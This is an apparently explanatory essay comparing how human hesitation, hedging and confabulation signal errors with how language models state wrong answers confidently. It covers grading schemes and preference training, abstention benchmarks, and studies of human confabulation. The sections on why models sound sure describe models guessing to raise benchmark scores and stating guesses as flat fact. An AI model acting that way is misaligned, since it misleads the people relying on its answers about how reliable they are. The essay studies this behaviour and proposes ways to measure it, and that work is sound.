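According to the checking view, how many errors reviewers catch should depend mainly on what they compare an answer with, and very little on how sure it sounds. A hospital would have a clinician check every dose and treatment against the guidelines and the patient's record, even if the system reported 99% confidence. The hospital would also record what happened afterwards, so that staff learned where the system fails. A law firm would open every cited case and read the relevant passage.

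The reviewer in the earlier example had time to check only 20 of 100 answers. Under a strict version of this view, the institution must either pay for checks on the other 80 or leave them unused, even though most are correct.

### Which views can be held together

The missing-cue and shared-failing views conflict over whether human errors come with visible signs. Each could still be right about different kinds of work. For example, a surgeon may hesitate before a doubtful diagnosis but, years later, confidently give a false account of who was in the operating room.

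The missing-cue view is compatible with recoverable doubt if it concerns only the answers people see now. Schneier and Sanders advise asking a model the same question in several ways, which is a method of recovering doubt. Someone who accepts the shared-failing view can agree with them and expect models to become easier to review than people, since few experts would answer the same question twenty times.

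As practical advice, outside checking is compatible with any of the other views. It conflicts with recoverable doubt only when someone proposes to accept an answer without checking it because its confidence score is high. A hospital could check every drug dose and use the scores to decide which less dangerous answers to check first. The scores would be useful for this even if none were good enough to replace a check.

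### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to eight questions of fact.

1. How well do hesitation and hedging reveal experts' errors? The missing-cue view requires them to be clearly more common in wrong answers, while the shared-failing view implies little difference.
2. Why do models sound sure when they are wrong? If training suppresses doubt that a model could otherwise express, developers may be able to restore it. If the model has no information about its own reliability, better wording won't help.
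3. Do healthy experts confabulate as fluently as models do within their own field? Evidence from patients or from old memories can't settle this.
4. How often do people notice wrong AI answers? A low rate would be worrying under every view, but only a comparison with similar human errors can show whether AI makes review harder.
5. Does fluent wording make people believe wrong answers? If it does, a polished error does more harm than the mere absence of a warning would suggest.
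6. How well do token probabilities and repeated answers separate right answers from wrong ones? The recoverable-doubt view depends on this, and errors that a model repeats consistently are the hardest test.
7. Do people catch more errors when a system shows its doubt? They might ignore an accurate warning, or become suspicious of correct answers too.
8. How many errors do outside checks catch, and at what cost? If checks are cheap and thorough, cues hardly matter. If a check takes as long as doing the work again, reviewers will need some way to choose which answers to check.

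## How well human hesitation and hedging signal error

Hesitation helps a reviewer find errors only if speakers hesitate more when they feel unsure and feel unsure more often when they are wrong. If someone says "um" whenever she has doubts, but doubts her right answers as often as her wrong ones, her hesitation shows that she is unsure but doesn't help a reviewer find her mistakes.

### Hesitation and the feeling of knowing

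Much of the research follows Smith and Clark's *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993). Speakers answered factual questions aloud and rated their "feeling of knowing", or how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test. When the feeling was weak, they took longer to answer, said "uh" and "um" more, ended on a rising pitch and used hedges such as "I guess". In Brennan and Williams's *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), listeners judged whether the speaker knew the answer, and they gave lower ratings to answers that came late or ended on a rising pitch.

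Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, repeated both experiments on video. Twenty adults answered 40 questions from an intelligence test and Trivial Pursuit while the questioner sat behind a screen. Their feeling of knowing, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.75 for delayed answers and 0.93 for immediate ones. It averaged 0.81 for answers with an "uh" or "um" and 0.93 for answers without one.

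Unlike a pause before an answer, which suggests doubt, a pause before "I don't know" suggests some knowledge. Speakers who said "I don't know" at once had an average feeling of knowing of 0.31, but those who delayed averaged 0.60, presumably because they were still searching for something they half remembered.

Adults who watched clips of these speakers rated the sure ones at 0.79 for certainty and the unsure ones at 0.32. Krahmer and Swerts had picked the clips from the top and bottom of each speaker's ratings, so the result shows only that people can tell a very sure speaker from a very unsure one, which is easier than sorting the ordinary answers in between. The judges rated only certainty, not whether the answers were right. The speakers' own feeling of knowing averaged 0.94 for correct answers and 0.70 for wrong ones, so they usually felt fairly sure even when mistaken.

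### From doubt to error

Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, tested whether stumbling in speech predicts both confidence and accuracy. Fifty Turkish speakers thought aloud before answering 40 general knowledge questions, such as how many eyes a bee has, each with four options. The researchers counted fillers, repetitions, false starts and silences, and adjusted for the number of words. When people stumbled more, they later rated themselves less confident in the answer, but stumbling didn't predict whether the answer was right. The margin of error allows for a small effect but not a large one.

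The study may have missed a useful cue because of its design. Participants spoke about 37 words per question as they weighed the options, and the researchers counted any silence longer than a fifth of a second as a disfluency. By that standard, 96% of responses contained at least one, so a reviewer couldn't have decided which answers to check just by whether they contained a disfluency.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019), in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, found that statements with hedges or long pauses were more likely to be wrong. Twenty-two psychology students watched a one-minute film of a staged stabbing and answered open questions about it. Coders then marked the hedges, fillers and pauses longer than two seconds in 478 statements, about a fifth of which were wrong. In the fitted statistical model, the chance of error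 was about 15% for a statement with no hedges, 25% with one and 39% with two. It was about 17% for a statement with no long pauses and 35% with one.

These cues would help a reviewer, but much less than those of the imaginary expert described earlier, whose hedged answers were wrong nearly five times as often as the rest. Most statements with a single hedge or a single long pause were still right. The witnesses' stated confidence also predicted accuracy. When the researchers put hedges, pauses and stated confidence into one model, each still helped predict accuracy beyond what the other two did.

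*Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (2022) confirmed that pauses and hedges were the best predictors of error, and found that signs of effort still marked wrong answers when witnesses recalled the event again a couple of weeks later. "Uh" and "um" are less dependable. Smith and Clark found them more often in wrong answers, the 2019 experiment found no clear difference, and the 2022 study found them more often in right answers. A reviewer who treats every "um" as a warning may therefore check answers that are more likely to be right.

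### Loudness, pitch and speed

A speaker's voice might show that an answer is wrong even when the speaker feels no doubt. In *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, Goupil and Aucouturier (2021) looked for such signs in the pitch, loudness and timing of speech. A nonsense word such as "bazin" flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds. Forty participants, each tested alone, chose between that word and a similar one, said their choice aloud and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

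Correct answers were slightly louder than wrong ones, even after the analysis accounted for confidence. Pitch mostly followed confidence, rising and then falling in confident answers and falling and then rising in doubtful ones. But early in the word, pitch was also higher in correct answers than in wrong ones, whether or not speakers felt confident. Speakers' voices therefore carried some information about accuracy that their confidence ratings did not.

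The recordings carried only faint information about whether an answer was right. Software that compared their pitch, loudness and length scored 54.5% at telling right answers from wrong ones, where chance is about 50%. It reached 60% only for answers in which speakers had full confidence. Such a signal would be most useful for those answers, since a speaker who feels certain has no reason to hedge. However, Goupil and Aucouturier leave open whether human listeners can hear the difference, and the recordings were of single nonsense words, which are very unlike a consultant's opinion.

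Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, found a similar division in a memory task. Forty students learned the English meanings of Lithuanian words, spoke their answers and rated how certain they were. Louder answers were more often right (correlation of 0.12). Students were less confident in answers that ended on a rising pitch (correlation of −0.12 between final pitch slope and confidence).

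Stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.39, and final pitch correlated with confidence at −0.12. If pitch were related to accuracy only through confidence, the expected correlation between pitch and accuracy would be −0.12 × 0.39, or about −0.05, which is close to the observed −0.04. Loudness correlated with confidence at only 0.06, so the same calculation predicts a correlation with accuracy of about 0.02. The observed correlation was 0.12, so most of it must have another source, which Wilschut and colleagues take to be the strength of the memory itself.

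Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Accuracy shares about 1% of its variation with loudness and about 15% with stated confidence. A teacher in this experiment would have learned far more about whether an answer was right by asking "How sure are you?" than by listening to the student's tone of voice.

Speed is a poor cue because correct answers are faster in some tasks and slower in others. Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, analysed 3,344 statements by 51 witnesses to a filmed crime and found that correct statements were faster and louder, with shorter pauses. The students learning Lithuanian words, however, spoke more slowly when they were right. Correct answers were louder in all three experiments, but a listener who doesn't know how loudly someone normally speaks would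 struggle to use this cue.

### Listeners and the confidence heuristic

In the 2025 witness study, Gustafsson and colleagues also tested whether listeners pick up these differences. They played 100 short clips to each of 277 people in Sweden, the United States and India. Half the statements were wrong, and the listeners had to judge them by the sound of the voice, not the words. They accepted 65% of the correct statements and 59% of the wrong ones. The paper reports an overall accuracy of around 55%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

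The listeners' d′, which measures how well someone tells two categories apart, was 0.19. If their impressions of right and wrong statements follow two bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That comes to about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. The Swedes did not do significantly better than the Americans and Indians, who knew no Swedish. They might have done so if they had been free to use the words, because they could then have taken account of hedges.

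Listeners agree fairly well on what sounds certain. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021), 20 French speakers heard pairs of nonsense words whose pitch, loudness and speed software had altered at random. In one session they chose the word that sounded more certain, and in another the word that sounded more dishonest. Falling pitch made a speaker sound certain, and nearly the same pattern made a speaker sound honest. An expert who sounds doubtful therefore risks sounding dishonest, which gives her a reason to hide her doubt.

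Listeners can also take a cue to mean the opposite of what it does. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* describes a game in which speakers paused more often when telling the truth, while their opponents took pauses as signs of a lie. Lying is different from honest error, but a reviewer could misinterpret pauses in the same way.

Many listeners treat a speaker's confidence as evidence that a statement is true, a habit called the confidence heuristic. *The impact of speech disfluencies on the believability and recall of sentences* (2020) found that disfluent speech affected whether people judged a sentence to be true, possibly because they were reasoning about how certain the speaker was. The heuristic makes sense if confident people are more often right, as they were in the witness and vocabulary experiments, but it fails when a speaker always sounds sure.

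In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone had people evaluate imaginary financial advisers who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer an adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that adviser was overconfident.

Discovering a mistake can reverse people's preference for confident witnesses. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people assess witnesses who had made an error. Witnesses who had been confident about the error lost more credibility than those who had been unsure, and afterwards a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one. People apparently judged witnesses on whether they knew the limits of their own knowledge.

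This correction works only if the mistake comes to light. A surgeon's colleagues see how her patients do over many years and can learn how reliable her confidence is, but a client who consults a lawyer once may never learn whether the lawyer's confidence was justified. Experts who expect to meet their audience again also have a reason to express doubt honestly, because they could lose credibility if they don't. Hesitation and hedging may therefore signal error more reliably among long-standing colleagues than among strangers in a laboratory.

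### Hedges and contradictions in written work

A reviewer of written work misses most of these cues. A report has no loudness, pitch or pauses, and its author can delete false starts. Hedges do survive in writing. The coders in the 2019 witness experiment worked from transcripts, so a careful reader of the same transcripts could have used the hedges to find errors.

Those hedges came from people speaking without preparation. Professionals also hedge for reasons unrelated to how likely they are to be wrong. A lawyer may want to limit liability, a scientist may be following a journal's style, and a radiologist may want to prompt another scan. If a radiologist ends every chest report with "early pneumonia cannot be excluded", the phrase has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting wrong reports, which is no better than chance.

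Readers may also disagree about what counts as a hedge and how much doubt it expresses. Two trained coders marked the hedges in Gustafsson and colleagues' transcripts, and their markings matched exactly, in type and position, only 62% of the time. Terranova and colleagues found that even a single reader takes one phrase to cover a wide range of confidence.

Some professions deal with this by giving hedges fixed meanings. In BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for reporting breast scans, "probably benign" means at most a 2% chance of cancer, and "highly suggestive of malignancy" means at least a 95% chance. A clinic can compare these labels with later biopsies and follow-up scans to see whether its radiologists use them correctly. If they do, a doctor who reads "probably benign" knows roughly how often such findings turn out to be cancer. Readers of an ordinary legal memo have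 no such record for the word "probably", so they have to guess how often the author is wrong after using it.

Contradictions also survive in writing, and a contradiction proves there is an error somewhere. If a scan report describes a mass in the left lung and its conclusion puts the mass in the right lung, a reader can see the problem without looking at the scan. The absence of contradictions proves much less, because a radiologist who has misread the scan will describe the same false finding throughout. Careful authors also remove contradictions before anyone else reads the draft, either by correcting the mistake or by making the rest of the text agree with it.

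Contradictions aren't peculiar to human work, either. Claude Opus 4.6 produced one in its comparison of two business deals.

### How much reviewers lose

In speech, the lost error cues are real but modest. Tone of voice is almost useless to an ordinary listener, though long pauses and hedges are more useful. In the 2019 witness experiment, a reviewer who checked statements with one long pause would have found errors about 1.6 times as often as one who checked at random. The corresponding figure for the imaginary expert, whose hedged answers were wrong nearly five times as often as her others, was 2.5 times.

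The loss of error cues is probably smaller for finished documents. Written work lacked pauses and tone before language models existed, and writers hedge in professional prose for many reasons. The "smell" that referees find missing from AI papers was mainly a sign of an incompetent author, not of a competent author's doubts about a particular claim.

This weakens the missing-cue view for the review of written work, where its supporters most often apply it. The view is stronger for conversations in which a colleague can hear an expert stop and think. The finding that listeners accept wrong statements nearly as often as right ones supports the shared-failing view. But that view's claim that right and wrong answers come across alike is too strong, since witnesses paused and hedged more when they were wrong.

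The vocabulary experiment is an encouraging analogy for the recoverable-doubt view, because asking people how confident they were revealed more than their voices did. If models' confidence is at least as informative as people's stated confidence, showing it could more than replace what a listener gets from a human voice. About 15% of the unhedged witness statements were wrong, which supports the checking view. A reviewer who checked only the hedged statements would have missed all of those errors.

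Nearly all these results come from volunteers answering trivia questions, recalling a film or learning words. Experts may differ, because overconfident ones may show less doubt than students do, and experienced ones may know better when to show it. Radiology would be a good field in which to test this, because many radiologists dictate their reports. Researchers could collect the recordings, the finished texts and the eventual diagnoses for the same patients. They could then calculate one AUROC for how well the pauses and hedges in the dictation predict errors, and another for the hedges left in the text. The difference would show how much information about errors is lost in the written report. Scoring a model's reports on the same scans the same way would show whether its hedges are less informative than the radiologists'.

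## Why models sound sure when they are wrong

Language models learn mostly from finished writing, which lacks the hesitations of speech. This is probably one reason their wrong answers sound confident. Later training also affects their tone and whether they answer at all when they have little relevant information.

### Learning from finished prose

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. People who write reference books and news reports usually settle their doubts before they publish. If they don't know someone's birthday, they usually look it up or leave it out. Their work therefore gives a model many examples of flatly stated birthdays and few admissions of ignorance.

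Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will make some false statements even if the training text contains no errors. They compare writing with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half randomly chosen false ones, and count the model as judging a statement true if it gives that statement a high enough probability. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

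A base model's error rate is the share of its own output that is false, and its misclassification rate is the share of a mixture of true and false statements that it misjudges. The error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate when the model is well calibrated and there are far more possible false statements than true ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that miscalibration is small after pretraining. For birthdays, false statements far outnumber true ones, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A base model that misjudges 10% of the mixture will therefore give a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time.

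A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would predict its training text very badly, so pretraining discourages this behavior. Models are especially prone to hallucinate facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

This theorem explains the errors but not their tone. Pretraining on edited prose may account for some of the tone but not all of it, because the base models in one experiment had evidently learned to hedge. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked older models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA-2 family to answer questions and indicate their certainty. The base models used more hedges than "strengtheners", phrases such as "I'm certain". In versions that had been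 through a later stage, preference training, strengtheners were more common.

### Preference training and hedges

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

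Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on 183 questions about capital cities, each paired with the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. A language model trained on these scores would learn to drop both hedges and strengtheners and make flat statements, such as "It's Nouakchott."

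The human choices behind this reward model show a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse, so these figures don't prove that people dislike hedging itself. The reward model's scores are better evidence on that point, since the replies it scored differed only in how they began.

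These results come from models available in 2023, and developers have changed their methods since. Terranova and colleagues found that, in newer open models, training a base model to follow instructions made its internal confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the confidence values matched accuracy less closely. The confidence that models stated in words or numbers became better calibrated. Later training can therefore improve a model's information about its own reliability, rather than simply erasing it.

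### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues put more of the blame on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Developers want their models to score well on these tests. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

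Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by answering and 0 by declining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

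p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the model's average score only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's text gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model does better to decline. At 80%, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so answering is better.

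A made-up example shows how much the choice of penalty matters. Two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 70 of the answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The cautious model declines to answer the other 30 and finishes with 70 right answers. The second model guesses, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and finishes with 76 right answers.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Cautious model's score | Guessing model's score |
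|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 52 |
| 3 | 75% | 70 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 70 | −140 |

The guessing model scores higher than the cautious one only when wrong answers lose no points, as on most benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination will help, because the cautious model would still score lower on all the others. They want the main benchmarks to deduct points for errors and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers, so that the model can adapt. Some human exams, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam, already deduct points for wrong answers.

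The argument depends on how strongly developers tune their models to benchmark scores, which the calculation can't show. It also explains guessing better than it explains tone. A grader who only looks for the right date would give "I think it's September 30" the same mark as "September 30", but would give nothing for "Sometime in autumn", even if it is true. Grading thus pushes models toward specific answers, and preference training can then remove the "I think", leaving a specific guess stated as fact.

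Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than admitting failure.

### How often models hedge and what their hedges mean

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often models expressed confidence or doubt. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 differently worded prompts. Only 5% of answers contained any such expression when the prompt had no mention of certainty or request for reasoning, compared with 65% when the prompt included a request to express confidence or doubt.

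The models' expressions of certainty and doubt were somewhat informative about accuracy. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32% of the time, where random guessing would score 25%. If a reviewer ranked the answers containing one or the other by this distinction alone, the AUROC would be about 0.60, slightly better than the 0.55 for listeners who judged eyewitnesses by voice. But almost half of the answers with a strengthener were wrong, and the models rarely indicated how certain they were unless asked.

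Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether newer models use hedges consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" at the same level of confidence, a reader could learn to interpret it, even if that level was unusual. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate the internal confidence behind a sentence, they had the model answer the question again several times and counted how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. They averaged these estimates for each hedge.

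The averages were fairly dependable within a dataset but much less so across datasets. For GPT-5, a hedge's average differed from the model's internal confidence on new questions by 11 percentage points when the questions came from the same dataset and by 26 points when they came from another. A reader who learned how much confidence "perhaps" indicates in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could badly misjudge it on another.

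Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on this measure, with differences of 8 and 12 points, but this seems to be mainly because its hedges all meant nearly the same thing. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their average confidence was only 8% of the mean, half the figure for GPT-5. If "probably" and "possibly" both go with about 90% confidence, the confidence behind either word is easy to predict, but a reader learns almost nothing from which one the model used.

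Most models' hedges kept roughly the same order of confidence across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings dropped from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model.

Liu and Cohan count this as a failure, but it matters less to a reviewer deciding which answers to check, because the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the model hedged at all. But the models were following an instruction to hedge, so the study doesn't show how often they hedge for ordinary users. It also compares hedges with internal confidence rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how often hedged answers are wrong.

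Models can also choose the wrong words when someone supplies the probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 simulated predictions about events such as floods, cancer and allergic reactions to drugs. The models had to describe each event's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and say how certain the prediction was.

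The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again. But stronger phrases didn't reliably go with higher numbers, and the models were worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Giving them the summary figures directly didn't solve the problem, so at least part of it is in how they choose words. A model could therefore have accurate internal confidence and still express it badly. This is weaker evidence about the best models, because six of the nine tested were small open models and GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial one.

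### Stated percentages and differences between languages

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage avoids the vagueness of hedges, but the percentage can be worse calibrated. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They compared stated percentages, hedges, repeated answers and token probabilities as measures of confidence, and the percentages were the worst calibrated.

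The models tended to state their confidence in multiples of five. They were often overconfident, but they sometimes gave less than 25% confidence on questions with four options, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Their hedges were also poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.49, or 49 percentage points, when models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answered questions without options to choose from.

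Larger models can do better on average without becoming more informative, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Lee's small test.

Calibration was best in English. The difference was statistically significant for every other language except French, and language still mattered after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. AUROC was also higher in English than in French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese.

Readers' interpretations also differ between languages. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned more confidence to the most doubtful phrases in their languages than English speakers did to the English ones. Japanese speakers assigned less confidence to phrases meant to sound sure. A model that expresses the same doubt in Italian and English may therefore give the Italian reader a weaker warning. Only seven to ten people judged the phrases in each language, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

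### When models decline to answer

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer, or abstaining. Abstaining prevents an error instead of marking one, and it gives the reader a clear reason to look elsewhere. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures abstention with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each right answer adds to a model's net score, each wrong one subtracts the same amount, and declining leaves the score unchanged. In the grading argument's terms, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

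The benchmark also gives a hallucination rate. Among the questions a model fails to get right, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model that knows very little can have a low rate if it usually declines. In a September 2026 version of the results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

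Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, leads the current version of the benchmark with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

By contrast, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the benchmark. Fable 5.2 at various settings takes the top three places, the third with a net score of 64, so neither version of Gemini 4 can score higher than that. Given their 4% hallucination rate, each version therefore gets at most about 66% of the questions right, and declines or only partly answers at least about a third.

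Earlier Gemini models almost always guessed when they didn't know the answer. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a 91% hallucination rate for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

The table shows what these figures imply for every 100 questions. It includes Fable 5.1, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%.

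| Model | Benchmark version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54 | 40 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 | 1.1 | 66 or fewer | 4 or fewer | About 33 or more |

The two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable's improvement is probably real. Gemini's change in behavior is probably real too, because the hallucination rate excludes questions that a model gets right.

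Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43. Gemini 4 would beat that if it got more than about half of the questions right. A user may prefer Fable if they can easily check answers, and Gemini otherwise.

### Fewer errors or better warnings

Fable 5.2 declines or partly answers the same share of questions as Fable 5.1, but it makes about half as many errors because it gets more questions right. When Fable 5 came out earlier in the year, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* likewise attributed that model's lead mainly to accuracy, not to a lower hallucination rate. Gemini 4 signals far more often that it can't answer a question.

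Some models released in between guessed more than their predecessors. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 per 100 questions, as if Fable 5.1 had answered a few more questions with a 50% chance of getting each one right. Its net score stayed level, but a benchmark that grades answers only as right or wrong would have shown an improvement.

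Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar change in Claude Opus 5, which was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 but had a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document that describes the model's tests and risks, that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. These cases fit the argument that developers benefit when their models guess, but they don't show that benchmark scores were the reason for the change.

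OpenAI's figures suggest that its newer model makes fewer errors, but they don't show whether the remaining errors come with any warning. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) describes changes to the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. It also changed the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate. Astra did much better than Sol in both versions, but the size of the changes shows that such figures depend heavily on how a company calculates them. They also aren't comparable with the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, where GPT-6 Astra's net score in September was 44, one point above Fable 5.1's.

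The assured tone is lessening in one respect, since at least one leading model now often declines to answer where its predecessors guessed. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure wording, so its results don't establish whether the remaining wrong answers sound any less sure. If Fable 5.2 words its 12 wrong answers like its 79 right ones, about one in eight of those 91 answers is wrong, and a reader who sees only the answers can't tell which. The benchmark's questions are difficult, so errors should be rarer in everyday use.

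### Whether training can restore the warning signs

This evidence supports the recoverable-doubt view most. Developers can change raters' preferences and grading rules, and the difference between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 shows how far a model's behavior can move in about a year. How strongly Gemini 4 supports the view depends on how many right answers it loses by declining so often. A model that declined at random would also make fewer errors, even though it had no useful information about which of its answers were wrong. The studies of hedging suggest that it will be harder to get models to express doubt well than to get them to abstain.

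Supporters of the missing-cue view are right that the models of 2023 rarely expressed doubt unless asked. But Schneier and Sanders's claim that models are just as confident when wrong as when right is too strong, because hedged answers were wrong more often than answers with strengtheners. People also reward confidence in one another's answers, and many human exams encourage guessing, but this supports the shared-failing view only indirectly, since it doesn't show that experts' errors are as hard to spot as models' errors. The checking view gains support because the meaning of hedges is unstable, so a reader can't assume that "probably" means the same thing in a model's answers on different subjects.

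Researchers could test this directly by asking Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 the same questions in ordinary conversation, without telling them to express doubt. They would mark each reply as declined, vague, hedged or flat, and calculate how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC near 0.5 on the questions a model chose to answer would mean that its wording still doesn't warn readers of its remaining errors. Developers could run the same test on one model before and after preference training to see how much of the assured tone comes from that stage.

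## Whether fluent confabulation is distinctive to AI

Benchmarks and preference training help explain why models guess in a confident tone, but people make things up fluently without either. The view that people and AI share this failing depends on whether experts make things up as readily within their own fields.

### Confabulation in patients and healthy people

De Boer and colleagues call the confabulations of patients with severe memory loss "honest lying". Suggestion can produce false memories in healthy people too. Witnesses to a car crash may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. Similarly, a prompt such as "Explain why vaccines cause autism" makes a model more likely to give a confident false answer.

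The blog post *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023) also compares models with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. P.S. then pointed to a picture of a chicken with his right hand and a picture of a shovel with his left. His speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, but P.S. explained the shovel by saying he needed it to clean out the chicken shed.

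People with intact brains also explain choices whose causes they don't know. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

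Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) had people explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for choosing the wrong face, sometimes praising a feature that the woman they had actually chosen lacked. Raters found these explanations just as certain and specific as explanations of real choices.

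A listener therefore could not have picked out the false explanations by how certain they sounded. This is good evidence for the shared-failing view, but it concerns people's reasons for minor preferences. The eyewitnesses described earlier, by contrast, hesitated more when they got facts wrong. This may be because a witness has to search for a particular memory, while someone explaining a choice can use any reason that sounds plausible. If so, an expert might hesitate over a doubtful diagnosis but give a smooth, invented account of how she reached it.

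### Experts on the cases they get wrong

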